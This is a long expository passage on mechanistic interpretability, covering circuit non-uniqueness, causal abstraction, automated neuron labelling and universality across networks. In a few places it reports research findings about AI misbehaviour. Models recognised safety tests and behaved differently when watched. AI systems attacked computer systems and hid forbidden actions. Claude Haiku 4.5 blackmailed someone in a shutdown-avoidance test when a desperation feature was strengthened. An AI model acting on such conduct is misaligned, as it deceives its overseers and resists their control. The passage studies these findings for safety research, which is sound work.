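Chen and colleagues argue that even the three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain. Removing the second must lower accuracy via other routes that pass through the same parts of the model.

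When they banned all three edges, the search found no subgraph with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two sets by the order of the names. But within each set the correct name is always the first one mentioned, or always the second, so a subgraph could pick it by position alone. The three edges may be unnecessary only for these easier tasks.

### How the search affects the answer

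Setting an edge to zero gives later components an input they never receive in normal use, so a subgraph may work on its own by a method the full model does not use. The three-edge chain seems to do this. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters with ACDC, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. They also ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and two losses.

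| Method | Edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, missing edges patched | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, missing edges set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, match all of the model's output | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, get the task right | 320 | 35 | 644 |

When ACDC used patching, about half of a typical circuit appeared in every run, compared with about 14 per cent when it used zero ablation. Much of the disagreement between ACDC's circuits therefore comes from zero ablation.

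The difference in the last row comes from the loss. It can't come from zero ablation, because Edge Pruning patches the edges it leaves out. One version of the loss rewards a circuit for matching the full model's probability for every possible next token, while the other rewards it only for choosing the right name. Circuits found with the stricter loss had far more in common. Chen and colleagues suspect that this stability is superficial, because the stricter loss preserves edges that have nothing to do with the task. Another reading is that the looser loss accepts any circuit that produces the right name, even one the full model doesn't use, much as Drori's search found a circuit for a nonsense rule.

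Circuits can also vary without optimisation. Edge attribution patching has no switches to train, yet it gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences. The extreme case of two nearly separate subgraphs depends on a search designed to produce it, but circuits disagreed to some extent with every method they tried.

### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues explain their results with the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. They assume that, for small changes, the model's preference for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions from its edges. The number of possible subgraphs grows so fast with model size that many must have nearly the same sum.

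For example, there are 30,045,015 ways to choose 10 edges from 30. If each edge contributes between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 10,000 intervals of 0.001, at least one interval must contain the totals of more than 3,000 choices. The totals don't even have to match this closely, because the model gives the same answer as long as the correct name has the highest score.

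Chen and colleagues prove that some of these equivalent subgraphs have little overlap, but this does not show that the model contains several algorithms. For example, the five neurons that count to three have ten sufficient circuits, but the network does not count in ten different ways.

### A network small enough to check completely

A model the size of GPT-2 has too many subgraphs to test them all. In separate work from 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises their finding that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. This happens whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

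A network with four neurons is enough to see both kinds of ambiguity. Let a and b be inputs that are each 0 or 1. The network has to detect when exactly one of them is 1, and it answers "yes" if its output is above 0.25:

p = max(0, a − b)
q = max(0, b − a)
r = max(0, a + b)
s = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = ½(p + q + r − 2s)

There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep, including keeping none. Six of them give the right answer on all four inputs. The smallest are {p, q} and {r, s}, which share no neurons. The network uses two different methods: {p, q} checks for "a without b" and "b without a", and {r, s} counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if both a and b are 1.

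The pair {r, s} can also be interpreted as computing "at least one" minus "both". We can rewrite r − 2s as (r − s) − s, where r − s is 1 if at least one input is 1, and s is 1 if both are. The weights are the same under either interpretation, and we can't determine which is correct by ablating these two neurons.

### When a description fits a network

Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, gives an exact standard for comparing an algorithm with a network. The researcher first pairs each variable V in the algorithm with a set of activations N in the network. Then they take two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the base but replace N with its activations on the source, and do the same with V in the algorithm. The description fits if

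network(base, with N from the source) = algorithm(base, with V from the source)

for every pair of inputs, and likewise when they replace several variables at once. When the match is imperfect, researchers can report the share of pairs for which it holds.

The Texas experiment was close to a test of this kind. Suppose the algorithm finds the state that contains a city, then that state's capital. If the base prompt mentions Dallas and the source prompt mentions Oakland, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to "Sacramento", as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

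In the four-neuron network, the test rules out a claim that ablation would support. Suppose someone proposes that {p, q} represents the network's verdict on whether exactly one input is 1. That pair is sufficient, since it gives the right answers with r and s switched off. Now take a = 1, b = 0 as the base and a = 0, b = 0 as the source. If the proposal were right, replacing p and q with their source values would change the output from "yes" to "no". But r and s still contribute 0.5, so the output stays "yes". The description fits only if the verdict is assigned to all four neurons together.

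Causal abstraction, by contrast, tests a circuit inside the working network. A similar test might show what Chen and colleagues' subgraphs have in common. For example, A and B might both carry the information that "John" has already occurred, but along different edges. If replacing that information in either subgraph changed the full model's answer in the same way, A and B would be partial views of one algorithm. Chen and colleagues point out that their subgraphs distribute edges differently over the layers and share very few edges in the middle and late layers. But we cannot tell from an edge's location what information it carries, and parts of Nikankin and colleagues' picture and text circuits were interchangeable even though the circuits had few components in common.

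Descriptions at different levels of detail can also fit the same network. "The model finds the state, then its capital" and a longer account of how it finds the state could both be true, because the longer account adds steps to the shorter one. They would conflict only if they implied different results for the same intervention.

Sun and Toneva add that passing such a test is necessary but does not guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. This is partly because the researcher has to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, and a complicated enough translation between them may do the computation itself, much as a powerful probe can.

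### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation. Researchers might be able to answer this without knowing what the interpretation is. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

In practice, they approximate the set of all such networks. For each model, they create variants by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm alone. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, neither should be closer on average. In each of n rounds they make this comparison once from each model's side, and they count the number of times, s, that the model's own variant is at least as close. Their score is

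congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the model's own variant wins 10 of them, s/n and the score are both 1, so this test can't distinguish the models. If the model's own variant wins all 20, the score is 0.

They first tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each, with different weights and architectures. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a match.

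They next studied the names task in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one that recurred in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. If this result holds up, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to a version with 2.8 billion parameters.

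The evidence from the language models is weaker than that from the hand-written ones. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and design as well as in their circuits, and any of these differences could make their representations less alike. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva cannot explain. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If several circuits can do the task, changing what lies outside one of them may damage another.

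### Two teams change direction

A complete account of a large model would have to deal with these ambiguities for every behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and thought that even a nearly complete account of a network was still far out of reach.

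One of its reasons is closely related to the problem of multiple circuits. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate, as the backup name movers do, so causal interventions don't give clean information. The team also listed superposition, especially across layers, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Models increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complex. Networks designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced models.

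Google DeepMind now prefers problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and have a measurable test of success. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of certain safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not need to know the circuit behind the behaviour. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

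The team still studies the insides of models. It investigates what causes particular behaviours, tries to extract hidden goals that other researchers have trained into a model, and uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for. It also accepts open-ended exploration, as long as researchers eventually test their insights on a concrete task. It regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it.

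Anthropic's team had been the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

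Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models' behaviour than with failures of circuit research. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team now works on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

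Some newer tools are not designed to find circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. An auditor can learn from such a description what information an activation contains, but not which components computed it.

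While some researchers have become less ambitious, Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared. He wants AI agents to run large-scale experiments to test explanations of neurons and circuits. Legible neurons would make each candidate circuit easier to understand, but researchers would still have to work out which candidates the network uses.

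## Naming the parts

The name "curve detector" stands in for thousands of weights. Once researchers trust such a name, they can use it to explain larger circuits without going back to the weights. An existing word is sometimes good enough, as it was for curves, but researchers had to invent the name "high-low frequency detector". Large models have too many neurons and features for people to name by hand, so language models now write most of the labels.

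The case for naming parts in this way has four premises:

1. A part has a stable role in the network.
2. People can state that role briefly.
3. The statement predicts what the part will do on new inputs.
4. The name carries over to contexts unlike the ones in which researchers found it.

A label that meets all four conditions works like a small scientific theory of the part, but a label can look convincing even if it fails one of them.

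### Labels that change with the text

Researchers usually infer a part's role from the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this method on BERT, a Google language model, with four collections of text. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

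Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours with a common topic, even if the direction itself means nothing.

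Some roles were more stable. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more common or steadily rarer as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27 per cent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in the Wikipedia passages. About 6 per cent of pairs changed in the same direction in both, roughly twice as many as expected by chance.

The "neurons" in this study are the numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a whole sentence. As with the numbers in a residual stream, there is no obvious reason to expect them to be meaningful, so it is not very surprising that random directions did equally well. The result is weaker evidence about neurons inside MLP layers, which have their own nonlinearity. The warning about relying on one collection of text applies to any part that researchers label from its top examples.

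### Triggers and effects

A part's role includes both what activates it and what it does to the rest of the network, but most labels describe only what activates it. This is how an automatic description could miss that the Llama neuron promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and an evangelist.

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two transcoder features that both seemed to mean "green". When they asked a model for the colour of grass, both features were active on the same word and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

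The researchers could tell the two features apart by the later features each one fed. The feature that mattered was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected mostly to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use to specify colours. So the researchers asked for the hex value of green while suppressing this second feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

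The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
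| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

There are only ten groups, and even the best score is far from 0. But the score in the top row is close to guessing, which is a problem for anyone who picks a feature by its triggers and expects it to control the model's behaviour. The same problem arose in a safety test that gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on that desperation. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

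Philosophers of mind have a related reason to look at effects. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused an error. Yet the state correlates just as well with "dogs, or horses in poor light", and if that is what it represents, there was no error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation alone can't solve it, and turn to theories in which what a state represents depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it.

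Researchers can check how later layers use a neuron's output to tell whether the neuron misfired or its label is wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "dog" might fire for a horse. If later layers use its output to raise only the score for "dog", the neuron has misfired. If they use it to raise the scores for both animals, the label is too narrow. A label that describes only the neuron's effect, such as "promotes the word John", is also inadequate because it leaves out when the neuron has that effect.

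### Vague words and missing words

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that more than 30 per cent of these labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Readers can't resolve these ambiguities as they would in conversation, by asking what the writer meant.

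Huang and colleagues suggest that an exact language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for describing neurons. That would work well for a neuron that responds to four-digit years, but it would be much harder for one that responds to sarcasm, because people recognise sarcasm without being able to write down a rule for it.

A deeper objection is that a network may draw distinctions for which people have no word. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They propose coining words for human concepts that we want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that we need to learn. A useful new word must be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to be informative.

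In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that encode it, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. These words express human concepts to the model. It is harder for people to learn the model's concepts, because a new word can reliably affect a model without anyone being able to explain what the word means.

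Chess offers an example of learning from a machine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept the directions that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples.

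Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The study had no comparison group and only four players, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Still, it suggests that people can learn an unfamiliar category from examples before anyone has named it or described it in words.

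### How labels are scored

A label can be checked only if someone turns it into predictions. Bills and colleagues introduced a procedure for doing this automatically:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 reads only the label and predicts the neuron's activation at every token of some other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

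This test, called simulation, is expensive and can give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops cheaper tests, gives the example of a simulator that marks "stop" in every context and still achieves a high correlation. In its alternative, called detection, a language model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. The passages include weak activations as well as strong ones. A variant called fuzzing highlights some words, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

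Synthesis starts from the label instead. Someone writes new text to fit it, and researchers check whether the neuron fires. Computers can also search for inputs that activate a neuron, but *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports that the results are often ungrammatical. The neuron may then be responding to something incidental, such as repetition.

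Researchers have begun to label biological neurons in much the same way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a network trained to imitate individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. For each neuron, the researchers made a label from captions of the 15 images that excited it most. If the neuron had some activity at rest, they made a second label from the 15 images with the lowest responses. Labels based only on top examples leave out what suppresses a part.

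### Why high scores can mislead

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels from the OpenAI project, all from the top 0.6 per cent by score. They collected words and phrases that fitted each label, and others that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired for 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted its label, and only 50 per cent of the phrases that made it fire fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not for one about Thursday.

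The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The wrong label would usually get a perfect score.

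Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most of their tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

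Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best fifth of them accounted for about 80 per cent of the layer's effect. The model had relevant neurons, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. That result does not hold in general, because Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama that could switch an answer from a capital to its state.

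### Goodfire's labels

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire reported much better results for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their AI agents ran experiments on a neuron before describing it, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from a fixed set of passages. They then used the descriptions in three tests.

For detection, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is an easy comparison. The label "ships" is too broad for a neuron that represents the *Titanic*, but it would still score well because few random passages mention any ship. Small error rates also matter when a neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fired in one passage in a thousand and the judge wrongly expected activity in 5 per cent of passages, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every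 real case.

Their simulation test measures how much errors in the descriptions affect the model's predictions. Switching off a neuron makes those predictions worse. The researchers replaced the missing activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible substitute could repair. For instance, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute removed 0.008 of that, the predicted activations would remove about 0.006. This is more informative than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the output. However, the figure covers only the neurons' strong activations.

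In the synthesis test, text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text would be very hard if the description had missed the neuron's main trigger. But the test measures only a neuron's peak response, so a description could pass while leaving out a second role.

Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline when analyzing what neurons compute. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. If random directions were also as easy to describe as MLP neurons, good descriptions would not be evidence that neurons are the network's own units.

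These results may differ from Huang and colleagues' because of the newer model, the use of experiments to produce the labels, or the different tests. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the strong activations that have most of the effect. Some of the earlier errors may therefore have had little effect on the model. Running the earlier tests on the new labels, especially with near misses such as Wednesday and Thursday, would help show how much the labels themselves have improved.

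### Accurate labels for untrained networks

A label can predict new cases without showing anything about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each autoencoder and to do the fuzzing test.

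In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random transformers as for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the largest. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared. The scores then fell to near chance.

A transformer with random weights still starts from the same numbers whenever it processes the same token, which helps explain the result. A feature can therefore fire reliably for the word "because", and a label that names this word is correct. The usual scores measure whether a label is accurate, but not whether the feature is abstract. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the same entropy formula that Harrasse and colleagues applied to languages. Features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens in trained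 transformers, but not in random ones.

A sparse autoencoder may not need much training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed some components of autoencoders at random values and found that these autoencoders matched fully trained ones on all the standard measures. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders often failed to find those features.

Both results concern sparse autoencoders, but the same check would be useful for neurons. If agents could describe the neurons of a randomised Qwen equally well, we could learn little about training from the accuracy of Goodfire's descriptions.

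### When a name marks a real category

Some evidence suggests that names carry over to new contexts. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer of Llama to another and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a name based on a neuron's effect doesn't depend much on which layer the neuron is in. Names may carry over less well when the input changes. testingthewaters would like Goodfire's methods tested on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

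No finite set of tests can guarantee that a label will hold in the next context. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence fits both words equally well, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue. Goodman called words that support predictions "projectible", and thought that people's past success in using a word helps make it projectible.

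A label such as "the meanings of songs on Quora, dates on Wikipedia and things taken out of pockets in novels" would be just as artificial for BERT's neuron 221. It would fit everything Bolukbasi and colleagues reported about the neuron, but it wouldn't help predict how the neuron responds to a fifth collection of text.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine connected projectible words with kinds, groups of things that really are similar. People are born with a sense of what is similar to what, and natural selection has made it a fairly good guide to the world. Science can correct it, as zoologists did when they stopped classing whales as fish. The people and language models that label a network's parts rely on human ideas of similarity, but the network's groupings come from training to reduce a loss, so they can join things that seem unrelated to us, such as the two Johns.

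Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds is easier to apply to circuits. In his view, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together, though no single property has to appear in every member. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another largely because they share ancestry and interbreed. Boyd also held that a kind's usefulness depends on what a science is trying to explain, so a category can be real without suiting every purpose.

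On this view, a label marks a real category when a mechanism explains why the inputs that activate the part belong together. The curve detectors qualify because their weights explain why curves of one orientation excite a neuron whatever object they appear in. The features of a random transformer can qualify too, but the category may be only a single word, and the mechanism existed before training.

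The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is a harder case, but an experiment could apply the standard to it. If the neuron responds to a shared V shape, as Cammarata now thinks, switching off the earlier neurons that detect this shape should weaken its response to both cats and cars. If only the response to cats weakened, the neuron would be detecting two separate categories, and "V shape" would be the wrong name for it.

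## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits

A name such as "curve detector" is far more useful if other networks contain the same part. Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that other networks usually do. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but had little evidence about anything more complex.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the claim into a strong and a weak version. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that such networks follow common principles, but each implements them with features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. If only the weak version holds, researchers who understand one network know what kinds of parts to look for in another, but they still have to examine it to find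 out which ones it has.

### What counts as a match

The easiest way to test whether two networks have learned the same feature is to run them on the same inputs and check whether a neuron in one is active when a neuron in the other is. Olah and colleagues imagined a case where this test fails. One network has a detector for fur texture, and another has a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies. The two detectors could be highly correlated even though they are importantly different features.

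The correlation could be misleading because detectors for different features can have similar activations. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show dogs and another 100 show fur but no dog. If the dog detector has an activation of 1 for the 1,000 dog photographs, the fur detector has an activation of 1 for all 1,100 furry photographs, and both have an activation of 0 otherwise, their correlation is about 0.95.

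Designed inputs can distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector. A picture of a fur coat should activate only the fur detector, and a plain outline of a dog should activate only the dog detector, if either. But two neurons that respond alike in every such test might still compute their responses differently. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to show that two networks share a circuit by matching features in several layers and then finding the same pattern of weights between them in each network. High-low frequency detectors come close to this standard, since several image networks build them from the same two mixtures of earlier neurons.

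The answer also depends on how different the networks are. They differ least when they have the same design and training data but different random seeds. Researchers expect networks that differ in size, data or design to have less in common, so comparing networks across seeds gives a rough upper limit on how much separately trained networks share.

### Neurons that recur

In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, summarise the answer as the same subspaces but not the same directions within them. For example, one network might have two neurons with activations u and v, while another has neurons with activations

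(u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2

Each pair can be computed from the other, so the networks carry the same information. But if u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no neuron in one network correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's most highly correlated partner in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some would correlate by luck, so they also looked for the best partner after randomly rotating each layer's activations. This keeps the information in the layer but destroys the individual neurons. Their score was

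excess correlation = average best correlation with a neuron − average best correlation with a rotated direction

They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. For instance, if its best partners had an average correlation of 0.8 and the best rotated directions reached 0.25, it would score 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and qualify.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed the threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis. Still, neurons with a close partner in one copy generally had one in all the others, so the matches do not appear to be accidental.

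The universal neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Most had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, and others to a comma just before the current token, a position in the text or medical writing. One lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that more than 80 per cent were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the model's predictions depend on them.

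This is strong evidence against strong universality for neurons, since even under the most favourable conditions at least 95 per cent of them had no close counterpart by this measure. It is weaker evidence about features, because a feature could lie along a single neuron in one network and along a combination of neurons in another. The matches rest on correlation, so some of them could pair neurons that detect different things that often occur together, such as fur and dogs.

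Copies of a model trained from different random seeds can look much more alike at a coarser scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens using measurements of how they relate to a model's attention heads. The maps from four seeds differed in detail but had the same overall layout, including a "fin" made of spacing tokens. The maps do not identify any shared neuron or circuit.

### Features that match after a rotation

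The residual stream has no special axes, so two models could store the same features in it along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m with different seeds and on a toy transformer that checks whether brackets match.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the residual stream of the others. In most layers, the reconstructions were worse than if the autoencoder had output the same average activation for every token. McCann then ran two copies on the same text and looked for the rotation R that brought their activations closest together:

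R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖²

Each row of A₁ and A₂ holds one copy's activations at one token. After this rotation, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the other copies' activations.

The rotations looked random. The distance between R and the identity matrix (no rotation) averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions should give √(2 × 512) = 32. This is not very surprising, because each copy starts from random weights and nothing in the design favours particular axes. It is more interesting that a single rotation could align the activations for so many different tokens.

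However, good reconstruction is a weak test of whether two models share features. In the toy model, the autoencoder also accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same averages and covariances as real activations, compared with about 98 to 99 per cent in the rotated activations. Much of the recovery might therefore come from matching these overall statistics.

A more direct test is whether the autoencoder's features are active at the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation reveals considerable agreement, but the copies are still far from identical.

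Other researchers train a separate autoencoder on each model and compare the two dictionaries. When McCann did this without rotation, at least 99 per cent of the entries in Pythia's middle layers had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. McCann concludes that the decoders match but the encoders do not, and that earlier studies relied too much on decoders.

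These figures are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If two models stored a feature along unrelated directions, the best match among about 4,000 entries in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The matches may be this close because the autoencoders began with the same random weights and kept many of their starting directions, much like the partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In that case, the matching entries would be weak evidence about the models.

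Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries of features, so a comparison between models needs a baseline from autoencoders trained on a single model.

McCann describes 2025 work in which Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and colleagues linked models of different sizes with an affine map, which can stretch and shift activations as well as rotate them. They used the map to transfer autoencoders from a small model to a larger one, which gave training on the larger model a head start.

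### Adding by rotation

Circuits are easier to compare when researchers know exactly what the network has to compute. The standard test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12.

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It used what researchers now call the clock algorithm, which is easier to follow with 12 numbers. Each number is a point on a circle, 30 degrees from the next, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 90, the position of 3.

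The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores each number a as the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The coordinates are about (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The result, (0, 1), is the point at 90 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer c by how close it is to that point:

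clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

Here 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With more numbers, neighbours score almost the same, so networks add up the scores from several circles with different spacings.

### The pizza algorithm

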